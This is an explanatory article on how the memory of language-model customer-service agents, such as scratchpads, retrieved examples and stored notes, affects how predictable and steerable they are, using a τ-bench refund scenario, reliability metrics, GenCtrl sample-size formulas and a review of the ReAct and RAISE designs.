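# Memory and the controllability of conversational agents built on language models

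## What an agent's memory holds and what it means to control the agent

A conversational agent is a program that carries out tasks by exchanging messages with a person, such as answering questions about a flat for sale, rebooking a flight or processing a return. In current agents, a large language model writes the replies and chooses the actions, but the model itself keeps no record of the conversation. The software around it stores text and includes some of it in the model's input for each reply, which gives the user a sense of continuity. People who build these agents often say that better memory makes the agents easier to control. Judging that claim requires knowing what the memory contains and what "control" means, and "control" is harder to define.

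### One prompt per call

In each call, a language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. Calls don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early attempt to lay out the parts of such agents, uses the programming term "stateless" for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point just as plainly. Beyond what training left in its parameters, the model can use only what is in its context window, the text it can read in one call.

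The companies that sell access to models describe them the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request, and OpenAI calls each request independent and stateless. Both companies now also offer to keep the conversation on their own servers, so that the developer sends only the newest message. The earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) again at each turn. Anthropic's page adds that developers can write the model's earlier replies themselves, so the interface treats invented replies the same way as real ones.

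*Position* (2025) points out that a model will not recall a commitment made earlier in a conversation unless someone puts that context back into the prompt. If an agent promised a refund in its third message, and that message is missing from the prompt for the ninth, the model writes the ninth with no record of the promise.

The software that does the putting back is the harness. It assembles the prompt, stores the memory and runs the tools, which are functions such as an order lookup that the model can request by name. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as two equations:

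$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $M_t$ is everything in memory, $R$ is the procedure that selects from it, and $g_t$ stands for the current goals. The model $\pi$, with parameters $\theta$, turns these into a reply or an action $a_t$. Then $U$ updates the memory, also using feedback $o_t$ from the environment and, if there is one, a reward signal $r_t$. A designer can change the stored text, how the harness selects from it, and how it is updated, all without changing $\theta$. Claims that memory improves control are mostly about these three kinds of change.

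### A refund agent and the prompt for one of its turns

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle returns for an online shop. It has a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, tools that read and change the database, a written policy, and a language model that plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a blue steel water bottle that cost $54.04, from order W2890441. Suppose the order has arrived and she paid by credit card. She has told the agent that she wants to send something back, and the agent has looked up the order and asked which item. She now writes, "The water bottle. Can the money go on my gift card?" To answer her, the harness builds a prompt from six pieces.

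An agent's memory starts with the *system prompt*, the designer's standing instructions. The prompt states the agent's role, describes its tools, and gives its rules. A returns-desk prompt in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) has a good, compact set of rules. The agent may act only on delivered orders. Refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Each order can have only one return. Before acting, the agent must restate the details and wait for the customer to confirm.

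Next the harness looks in the *external store*, which keeps text outside the prompt, in files or a database, so that it remains after the conversation ends. Davis's entry has two lines: she prefers brief replies, and she likes refunds on her gift card. The harness copies both into the prompt. This mechanism is simpler than the word "memory" suggests. Letta, a company that sells agent memory, describes a block in its documentation, *Memory blocks (core memory)*, as a labelled piece of text that the software puts before the rest of the prompt. A *tiered memory* splits memory into levels, with rules for moving text between the prompt and the store.

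Two *retrieved examples* come next. These are past or hand-written query-response pairs that the harness picks because their queries resemble the current one. In one, a customer wanted a mug refunded to a gift card, and the agent restated the item, the amount and the card, then asked the customer to confirm.

The *conversation history* comes next. It is the earlier turns of this conversation, as the harness passes them back to the model. So far it contains Davis's opening request, the raw result of the order lookup and the agent's question.

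The *scratchpad* comes next. It holds working notes that the model or the harness writes and that stay in the prompt during the task. It reads: "Identity checked. Order W2890441 delivered. Bottle $54.04, paid by credit card. No return yet." All of this is already in the history, within the lookup result, but the scratchpad repeats it in four short sentences.

Davis's new message goes last in the prompt. If all goes well, the model produces a reply that restates the return, including the $54.04 and the gift card, and asks whether that is right. When she says yes, the harness builds a new prompt with that exchange added, and the model outputs a request for the return tool that specifies the order, the item and the gift card. The harness runs the tool, and the order's status changes to "return requested". The harness then puts the result in another prompt so that the model can tell her about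 it. Handling her "yes" therefore takes two calls to the model, which keeps no memory of its own between them.

Some of the shop's rules hold whatever the model does. In τ-bench, for example, a tool call returns an error if it names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text in the policy. If the rule about waiting for a yes is one of these, it makes the agent more likely to wait but doesn't guarantee that it will. Memory is also text and influences the model in the same way.

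The parts differ in who writes them and how long they last:

| Part | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The designer | Every conversation, until the designer changes it | The designer |
| Conversation history | The customer and the model; the harness records it | One conversation | The harness, which can drop, shorten or rewrite turns |
| Scratchpad | The model or the harness | One task or one conversation | Whichever of them writes it, in a format the designer sets |
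| Retrieved examples | The designer, or past conversations | One turn; the pool they come from lasts until someone prunes it | The designer, by editing the pool or the selection rule |
| External store | The harness, the model or the designer | Across conversations, until someone deletes the entry | The designer, and the model if it has write access |

The lifetimes for the scratchpad, the history and the examples roughly follow *From LLM to Conversational Agent* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose RAISE design adds a scratchpad and retrieved examples to an agent that sells property. The developer decides whether the agent can write to the store. An agent can change both Letta's blocks and the file stores in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* unless the developer marks them read-only. For the refund agent, Davis's preferences for replies can be kept in text that the agent may rewrite, but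 the refund rules should be read-only.

### Predictable, steerable, and merely good

Liu and colleagues say that their design appears to enhance "controllability", but they don't define the word. In this subject, an agent can be called *controllable* to the extent that its designers can get the behaviour they specify, reliably and from any starting point in a conversation. This requires both predictability and steerability. *Predictability* is how little the agent's behaviour varies when someone runs the same task again. *Steerability* is how far the behaviour changes in the intended way, and only in that way, when the designer changes an input.

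*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies terms from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to dialogue with a model. An output is reachable from a given starting point if some sequence of inputs leads to it. The system is controllable over a range of outputs only if it can reach all of them from every starting point. Suppose the refund agent refuses a forbidden refund when the customer asks in her first message, but grants it when she asks in her twelfth, after a long exchange about gift cards. The designer can get the right behaviour from this agent from some starting points, but not from all of them.

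The words "only in that way" address a different problem, side effects, which are changes that nobody asked for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) divide a model's steering error into side effects and miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the change the user asked for. For example, a request for a longer text has a side effect if it also makes the text more formal. Similarly, if the designer forbids refunds to gift cards and the agent also stops letting customers pay for an exchange with one, the agent is following the rule, but the rule has had a side effect.

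The terms are not settled, which matters when comparing studies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "consistency" for behaving the same way from run to run, and "predictability" for a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. It treats both as independent of raw capability, a separation worth keeping whatever terms a study uses.

Suppose the refund agent sends every refund to the credit card, although the rules allow a gift card and Davis asked for one. In fifty runs of her conversation, it makes the same mistake every time. Because the agent is predictable, its designer can find the fault in a single transcript and quickly see whether a repair worked. An agent that picks the gift card in thirty of fifty runs is right more often but harder to repair, because one good run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked.

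Now suppose the agent handles every request correctly, and the shop then decides to stop issuing refunds to gift cards. The designer rewrites the rule, but the agent keeps granting these refunds to the one customer in ten who asks for them. It serves the other nine properly, so its score falls only to 90 percent. Someone watching only the average would see a slight decline and could miss that the designer's change had no effect. The agent is still predictable, since it makes the same mistake each time, so an agent can have one half of controllability without the other.

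### Why memory might help, and why it might hurt

Memory may make an agent easier to control partly because it can restate a rule or a fact where the model is about to use it. In an ordinary agent, the policy is at the top of the prompt and the order record is partway through a growing transcript, so the model has to combine the two again at every turn. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fetch the right record but later act on a stale or mistaken version of it, or that make well-formed tool calls the policy forbids. In its design, the harness copies tool results into a structured record and prints that record into the prompt before every model call, while separate code checks each action that would change the database. Only the printed record is memory in the sense used here, since the check would restrain the agent even if the model ignored all its notes.

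The other reason is that people can edit text. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that revising the prompt can redirect a model without any change to its parameters. If the shop wants to stop issuing refunds to gift cards, it changes a sentence, and the next call reads the new one. For conversations already under way, a developer can append a new system instruction, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. The model is meant to give that instruction precedence over earlier ones and over what the user says, but the shop would still have to test whether its agent does. Anthropic's file stores also keep a version of every change, so a designer can find out when a bad entry appeared and correct it.

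Each piece of text added to a prompt can reduce the influence of the rest on the reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that each added token draws down. It attributes this to the transformer, the usual architecture of these models, which relates every token to every other. This makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, which the model has more trouble keeping track of as the text grows. The article recommends finding the smallest set of useful tokens that gets the desired result. A designer who adds examples, notes and customer history to make an agent obey its rules also makes the rules a smaller share of what the model reads.

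Some of the added text will be wrong or out of date. Du warns that stale or made-up memories can be worse than none, and that the damage compounds because the agent's actions determine what gets stored, which then shapes its later actions. If a note in the scratchpad wrongly records that Davis has already used her one return, the agent may refuse her a return for the rest of the conversation. If the harness then saves that note to the external store, the agent may refuse her next month as well.

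The two problems occur together when a rule changes. If the designer removes gift cards from the system prompt, the retrieved example about the mug still shows an agent agreeing to one, and Davis's entry in the store still records that she likes her refunds on gift cards. In any conversation already under way, the history may contain the agent's own offer of a gift card. All of that text works against the edit, and the designer may not remember that it exists. An agent with no examples, store or earlier turns would have only the edited prompt to follow.

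## Measuring whether an agent is predictable and steerable

To find out whether leftover text keeps a rule change from taking effect, a designer has to run the agent more than once. If the agent grants a gift-card refund after the edit, the old example about the mug may be the cause, or the agent may grant such refunds one time in ten whatever its memory holds. So it makes sense to measure predictability first, because testers can't tell what an edit did until they know how much the behaviour varies when nothing changes.

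### The same task, several times over

Most published scores give the average share of tasks an agent completes, but two agents with the same average can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose a tester runs two agents eight times on each of four tasks, and both average 75 percent. The steady agent solves three of the tasks every time and never solves the fourth, while the erratic agent succeeds in six of its eight trials on every task. A shop could give the steady agent three kinds of request and send the fourth kind to a person, but it couldn't rely on the erratic agent for any of them.

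These two agents get very different scores on pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it alongside τ-bench and modelled it on pass@k, a code-generation measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten candidate programs through unit tests and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit a shop whose agent issues refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is issued.

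If an agent succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. For the steady agent and k = 4, it equals 1 on three tasks and 0 on the fourth, so pass^4 is 0.75. For the erratic agent it is 15/70 on every task, so pass^4 is 0.21. Raising its success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32. That shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because chance errors in an observed success rate don't cancel out when the rate is raised to a power.

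Pass^k still mixes competence with predictability. The refund agent that sends every refund to the credit card, in fifty runs out of fifty, scores zero on that task, although nobody could ask for a more predictable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has a measure that treats steady failure and steady success alike. The variance of a pass/fail result with success rate $\hat p$ is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the outcome consistency for a task:

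$$1 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{0.25} = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

The credit-card agent scores 1, and the agent that picks the gift card in thirty of fifty runs scores 0.04. With few runs, the score tends to be too high. An agent that succeeds half the time by chance should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

Both measures need a pass or a fail. For work with graded scores, such as summaries, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran each instruction ten times and scored every run from 0 to 100. They call the 90th percentile of those scores *aptitude*, and the distance from there down to the 10th percentile *unreliability*:

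$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

This measure separates two possible causes of a poor average, low best scores and wide variation between runs, which need different fixes. It works badly on pass/fail tasks because, with ten runs, two failures already raise the gap to the full 100 points, and five failures produce the same gap.

| Agent | Average | pass^4 | Outcome consistency | Unreliability |
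|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: three tasks always, one never | 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Erratic: six of eight trials on every task | 75% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Fails every task every time | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Testers should use pass^k to assess whether customers will get what they need, and outcome consistency to assess whether a fault will recur. Neither metric measures whether the agent took the same steps each time. For that, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares the runs' action sequences, both by how often each action occurs and by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one sequence into another. An agent that only sometimes checks an order before refunding it may have a perfect record until it handles an order that hasn't arrived.

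One way to reduce the variation is to set the model's temperature, which governs how randomly it picks each token, to zero. Laban and Hayashi found that this cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received complete instructions in a single turn, but helped far less when the instructions arrived over several turns.

### What a τ-bench score covers

Testers of agents like the refund agent usually get these numbers from τ-bench or one of its successors. The original has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the model playing the customer (the simulated user) follows an instruction that the agent never sees. Mei Davis's full instruction is harder than the exchange in the previous section. She wants to return the water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she wants the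 one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. For Davis, the bottle should be returned and the refund sent to her credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may take any steps, but it passes only if both checks succeed. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity, to make sure that each task had one right outcome.

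Checking the end state is fast and objective, but some violations can't be detected from the database. An agent that issues the return without waiting for Davis to say yes breaks the policy but still passes. To catch this, designers need to check the transcript separately.

Across repeated trials, the database and the customer's instruction stay the same, and only the wording of the messages changes. In the 2024 experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably began with the customer. This is realistic, but it means that pass^k on τ-bench measures the agent and the simulated customer together.

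In June 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2 percent of the retail tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was just under 25 percent. If it had had the same 61 percent chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

Models have since passed those averages. When Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, released τ³-Bench in March 2026, it reported that text agents with reasoning scored about 85 percent on customer-service tasks. On τ²-bench, the 2025 version, Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* lists 89.7 for GLM-5, an open-weight model. The new release added a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25 percent of the banking tasks, and only 40 percent when Sierra gave it exactly the documents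 it needed. The 40 percent is more discouraging for anyone building a memory, because the model failed most of the tasks even with the right text already in its prompt.

Predictability has not risen in step with average scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models from 24 months of releases on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability. On a 2026 Princeton leaderboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. The top agent has 83.1 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.77. Another has 80.8 percent accuracy but a consistency of 0.65, which is lower than the 0.69 of an agent with only 32.1 percent accuracy. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 averages 68 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67, but on pass^3 GPT-5.2 scores 53 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58. Both models now have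 successors, but the reversal shows why a tester shouldn't choose an agent by its average.

*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, on the same site, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, which is why the leaderboard's title includes the word "clean". Such faults distort the measures in different directions. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing fails every time, which lowers its pass^k and raises its outcome consistency. An ambiguous task can instead make a sound agent look erratic.

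Memory can contaminate an evaluation if it contains tasks from the test. *TAU-bench Airline* records that in December 2025 the Princeton group removed one agent's results from its leaderboard because the file of worked examples in the agent's prompt contained test tasks. Anyone who reports that retrieved examples improved an agent has to show first that none of the examples came from the test.

The simulated customers are another weak point, because an agent can have a high pass^k with one cooperative simulated customer and still be erratic with the public. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) used human customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, keeping the agent and the scoring the same, to measure how they differ from simulated ones. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that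 varies the simulated customers' personalities and adds telecom and telehealth tasks.

*τ^τ-Bench* (September 2026), the newest related benchmark, tests how well an AI agent can build a customer-service agent for a client. It has only one build for each of its 53 tasks, so it can't measure how predictable the builder is across repeated builds. Its evaluation ends when the builder submits the agent, before the client has had a chance to change a requirement, so it doesn't test whether the builder is steerable either.

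Yao and colleagues ran one experiment relevant to steerability, in which they deleted the policy from the agent's system prompt and tested it again. In the airline domain, where the rules are intricate, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2 percent to 10.8 percent. In retail it fell only from 61.2 percent to 56.8 percent, so most of its retail successes evidently came from common sense rather than the policy. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would obey a rule the shop had just rewritten.

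### Reaching a behaviour from any starting point

To measure steerability, a tester has to change something and observe the effect. In the broadest test, the tester determines which behaviours the designer's inputs can produce, and from how many different conversations.

In an early formal analysis, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) argued that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make a well-trained model produce any meaningful sentence, though perhaps with small probability. That is little help to the designer of a refund agent, who has a limited set of inputs and can't choose how customers begin. GenCtrl (Cheng and colleagues, January 2026) instead treats the model as a black box and estimates from many sampled conversations what a given set of inputs can achieve.

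The method describes a dialogue as a process with a *state* $x_t$, an *input* $u_t$ and a *readout* $h$:

$$x_t = \phi(x_{0:t-1},\; u_{0:t-1}), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

The state starts as the opening text $x_0$ and is then whatever the model generates at each turn. The input is anything the designer or user can vary. The function $\phi$ represents the model, which works from all the earlier states and inputs (0 to t − 1), and the readout turns its reply into a measurement $y_t$. For the refund agent, $x_0$ could be the first few messages of a real conversation, and the inputs could be alternative versions of a stored note about refunds. The readout could then sort the agent's reply into one of ten bins, such as refund to the card, refund to a gift card, exchange, refusal, or transfer to a person. If the measurement is a continuous score, the tester divides its range into bins.

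The *reachable set* of an opening collects all the outputs reachable from it after t turns:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\,y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ gives } y_t = y\,\}$$

Under the strict definition of controllability, a single unusual opening can rule out an output, so Cheng and colleagues relax the definition. Their *α-controllable set* contains the outputs that the inputs can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings, or nine in ten when α = 0.1. They also treat an output as negligible if the sampled inputs produce it with a probability below a threshold p.

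A model that can produce an output may not produce it on request. GenCtrl calls the match between request and output *calibration*. A tester measures it by comparing requested and actual outputs, using rank correlation, linear correlation and the average size of the error. Cheng and colleagues asked two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, for pictures with a given colour saturation. Both could produce the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation stayed below 0.1. A refund agent with calibration this poor would issue refunds to both cards and gift cards, but the note would have little effect on which one it used.

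A high average accuracy can also hide a lack of controllability. When asked for an odd or an even number, the small model SmolLM3-3B answered correctly nearly every time on average across openings, but it was not controllable over both because some openings caused errors.

### How many conversations the estimate takes

GenCtrl's practical contribution is a pair of formulas for the size of the sample. One gives the number of runs needed from each opening. If an output has a probability of at least p, then m runs all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such output is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring that this be no more than a chosen risk $\delta_R$, and solving for m, gives

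$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The other formula gives the number of openings. The tester draws k of them at random and keeps only the outputs that turned up from every one. Suppose that an output never occurs from more than a share α of openings. Its chance of surviving k draws is below $(1-\alpha)^k$. Cheng and colleagues turn this into a statement about the whole set with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average:

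$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ε is the amount of error the tester will tolerate in the estimated set, and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding that amount. An error is an output that doesn't belong in the set.

For the refund agent with ten bins, take p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and $\delta_C$ = 0.05. The formula for openings gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9) = 56.9, so the tester needs 57 openings. With $\delta_R$ = 0.001, the formula for runs gives log(0.0001)/log(0.95) = 179.6, so the tester needs 180 runs from each opening, or 10,260 conversations in all. These would cost about $6,300 at the 2024 price of a τ-bench retail conversation, 61 cents.

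The overall confidence is at least

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.999^{57} \approx 0.90$$

The exponent is there because the estimate relies on all 57 reachable sets at once, and each has its own risk of being incomplete. $\delta_R$ therefore has to be small. The conventional 0.05 needs only 104 runs per opening, or 5,928 conversations, which saves 42 percent of the conversations. But it lowers the confidence to $0.95 \times 0.95^{57}$, or about 5 percent, which makes the guarantee worthless. A small $\delta_R$ adds relatively few runs, since their number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta_R$. GenCtrl's software automatically picks the combination that needs the fewest conversations.

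The formulas give conservative estimates. In one check on a small model, about 40 runs were enough where the formula gives 104. Lowering p requires many more conversations. To catch behaviour that occurs once in a hundred conversations, the tester has to set p to 0.01, which raises the total to 52,269. At p = 0.05, an agent that makes a forbidden refund one time in a hundred may look as if it never does.

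A more basic limit is that an output counts as reached even if it appears only once in 180 runs. When the model's replies are random, the controllable set shows what the designer's inputs can produce but not how often, so a tester who wants dependable behaviour still has to measure the frequency. The guarantee also covers only the openings, inputs and readout that the tester sampled, so it no longer holds if the shop's customers start to write differently.

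The rule of keeping only outputs that turned up from every sampled opening is also flawed, because it can discard outputs that belong in the set. Suppose an output is reachable from 95 percent of openings and never occurs from the rest. It belongs in the set for α = 0.1, but the chance that it turns up from all 57 openings is $0.95^{57}$, again about 5 percent. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate leaves out nothing that belongs in the set, but this calculation contradicts that claim, as does an example in their own paper. In that example, each of four outputs is reachable from only three of four openings, so anyone who sampled all four openings would discard all four outputs.

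*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, November 2026) presented the method again as part of a wider programme for treating AI systems as control systems. Amo Alonso also co-wrote GenCtrl. The sample-size formulas differ only in notation, but the new version keeps every output that was reached from at least a fraction 1 − λ of the sampled openings, where λ corresponds to α. This matches the definition better and fixes the flaw just described.

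However, the number of openings still comes from the formula for the stricter rule. With 57 openings and a threshold of 90 percent, an output that is reachable from only 85 percent of all possible openings is kept about one time in eight, compared with about one in ten thousand under the strict rule. Amo Alonso and Pavone also leave out the factor $(1-\delta_R)^k$ and give the confidence as 1 − δ. A reader who put δ = 0.05 into both of their formulas would believe the result at 95 percent confidence, when GenCtrl's own theorem supports only 5 percent. The November paper therefore improves the rule for keeping outputs but doesn't supply a matching sample size. Until someone derives one, a tester who wants the guarantee should follow the January version, and one who prefers the looser rule should sample many more openings than 57.

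### Whether the agent acts on what it holds

GenCtrl shows how much a set of inputs can change an agent's behavior, but not whether the agent used a particular fact in its memory. When an agent sends a refund to the wrong place, a designer needs to know whether the harness failed to put the right fact in the prompt or the fact was there and the model didn't act on it.

The *ignore rate* isolates the model's part. It is the share of cases in which the right fact was in the prompt and the agent did not act on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, defined it for their benchmark, MERIT, where a task in one session depends on a fact from an earlier one. A customer might agree to a partial refund of a certain amount and ask the agent to wait. In a later session the agent has to issue that refund. A program first makes sure that the amount appears nowhere in the later session's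 inputs and that the agent's tools can't reveal it. Then it looks for the amount in the agent's tool calls:

$$\text{ignore rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases where every needed value appears in the tool calls}}{\text{cases where every needed value was in the retrieved memory}}$$

In one hard setting the rate was 45 percent, so it can be far too large to overlook.

Searching for exact values is inexpensive but slightly overstates how often the agent ignores a fact. A person who labelled 100 sessions without seeing the program's results agreed with it on 93. In the other seven, the program recorded the fact as ignored, but the person judged that the agent had used it, usually in a different format. The published rates of ignored facts are therefore best read as upper limits.

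The method works only for facts that end up as values in a tool call, which excludes Davis's preference for brief replies and the rule about waiting for a yes. A match can also be a coincidence. If the refund agent favours gift cards anyway, it will appear to be acting on her stored preference. MERIT avoids this by using values the agent could hardly guess, such as an unusual sum of money, and a tester can do the same. When the fact is a choice between two payment methods, the only way to find out whether the memory mattered is to change it and see whether the agent's choice changes.

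### Changing one stored item

In a *memory-edit test*, the tester changes one item in memory and keeps the model, the remaining memory, the tools, the database and the customer's instruction the same. The agent handles two groups of tasks with the old item and again with the new one. The edit should change what the agent does in the first group but not in the second.

If M is the original memory and M′ the edited one, the intended change is

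$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = P(\text{new behaviour} \mid M') - P(\text{new behaviour} \mid M)$$

over the tasks that the edit should affect. A side effect is any change in behaviour on the other tasks, beyond what shows up between two batches of runs with M alone. Without that second unedited batch, an erratic agent will seem to have side effects whenever someone edits anything.

Suppose the shop stops issuing refunds to gift cards, and the tester runs each kind of conversation twenty times. The agent declines a gift-card refund in one run before the edit and in seventeen after it, so the intended change is 80 percentage points. The tester also runs conversations in which a customer wants to pay for an exchange with a gift card, which the shop still allows. The agent accepts in all twenty runs before the edit, in nineteen when the tester repeats the unedited batch, and in thirteen after the edit.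 The new rule has also changed how the agent handles payments, which a test of refunds alone would have missed.

Conversations with the original and edited agents soon become hard to compare. Once the edited agent writes a different reply, the simulated customer answers differently, and by the fifth turn the two conversations may have little in common. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the tester can instead freeze a transcript at the turn before the decision, swap the stored item and sample only the next reply. Any difference then comes from the edit or from chance. The tester still has to run full conversations afterwards, since some failures appear only when the agent's own earlier replies have accumulated in the history.

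The choice of frozen transcripts matters as much as the choice of edit. For the gift-card rule, they should include conversations where the customer asks straight away, where she asks late, and where the agent has already offered her a gift card. Like GenCtrl, this test takes starting points into account, but it doesn't require ten thousand conversations. If the three runs that still grant the refund all come from transcripts containing an earlier offer, the designer can start by examining how that offer affects the agent.

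Another useful test is to change only the wording of an item. If rewording a refund rule changes how the agent handles refunds, the agent is responding to something other than the rule's content. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures something similar, prompt robustness, by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. However, the ratio compares only success rates, so an agent that gained on some tasks and lost on others could still get a perfect score. In a memory-edit test, it is better to compare behaviour task by task.

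Published experiments only approximate this test. Yao and colleagues delete the policy, which is a very large edit, and report just the effect on the overall score. Mishra and Mishra come closer. They insert out-of-date, contradictory or irrelevant records into 10 or 30 percent of an agent's memory, rerun the same tasks and measure how far success falls. This shows how much harm bad records do, but a designer who has just written a good record also needs to know whether the agent will follow it and otherwise behave as before.

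The weakness of a memory-edit test is that someone has to list in advance the tasks that the edit should not affect, and side effects are by nature unexpected. The tester in the gift-card example found the spillover only because exchanges were on the list. If the new rule had also made the agent refuse to tell customers their gift-card balance, the test would have missed it. Reading a few dozen transcripts from before and after the edit is slow, but it can reveal changes that no one thought to test for.

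## Judging the RAISE experiment

Liu and colleagues at Beike, a Chinese property company, made their claim about control in January 2024, before pass^k or GenCtrl existed to test it. The name of their design, RAISE, stands for Reasoning and Acting through Scratchpad and Examples. The claim covers these two kinds of memory combined with fine-tuning (further training of a model on samples of the job). Newer models have replaced the ones they used, but the experiment is still worth reading closely because it ties scratchpads and examples directly to controllability. Its results support a much narrower claim than the one they made.

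### ReAct, the design that RAISE extends

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between thinking and acting. (Yao later led the work on τ-bench.) The model writes a thought, such as "I need the year this house was built", then requests a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it can answer. Formally, they enlarge the set of actions $A$ with the set of all possible text $L$:

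$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

An action from $L$ is a thought. It changes nothing outside the agent, but it stays in the prompt, so the context for the next step is $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. ReAct therefore already keeps working notes, but only for the current task.

The thoughts helped in some settings. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71 percent of 134 games, compared with 45 percent for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, ReAct scored 27.4 percent, slightly below the 29.4 percent for a model that reasoned without tools.

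ReAct's results also show how much the choice of examples matters. For each type of chore, the researchers wrote three worked examples and made six prompts by picking two of them and varying the order. The success rate averaged 57 percent across the six prompts and was 48 percent with the worst. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the 23-point gap between the best and worst prompts came from the examples and their order rather than random sampling.

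Yao and colleagues also called ReAct controllable, and they illustrated this with an ALFWorld run in which the agent failed after writing a thought that contained a false statement. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the run succeeded. The researchers picked this single run, so it shows only that such an edit can work. But changing the text in the prompt and watching what the agent does next is the right kind of experiment.

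The thoughts may contribute less than ReAct's results suggest. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, altered the worked examples and ran ALFWorld again. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3 to 43.3 percent when they moved all the thoughts to the beginning of each example, and to 36.6 percent when they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. Claude Opus's rate fell from 56.6 to 30 percent with the stock phrase, so at least one model was using the content of the thoughts. Success dropped sharply when the examples showed a different type of chore. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct depends mostly on examples that closely resemble the query, and RAISE adds a mechanism for finding such examples.

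### The loop and the 948 scenes

When a buyer sends a message, RAISE's harness first updates the memory with the new query and any other new information. It then retrieves examples for that query. The model plans by writing a thought and choosing one of twelve tools, which cover topics such as a listing's details, price changes, tax policy and loan policy. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the scratchpad, and the model can then plan again. Once it has enough information, it summarises what it found in a reply.

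Fixed rules determine when the harness updates the scratchpad and fetches examples. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) treats this as a weakness, because a conversation that departs from the expected pattern may not trigger the right update. Fixed rules are also an advantage, because a designer who knows them can work out what will be in the prompt.

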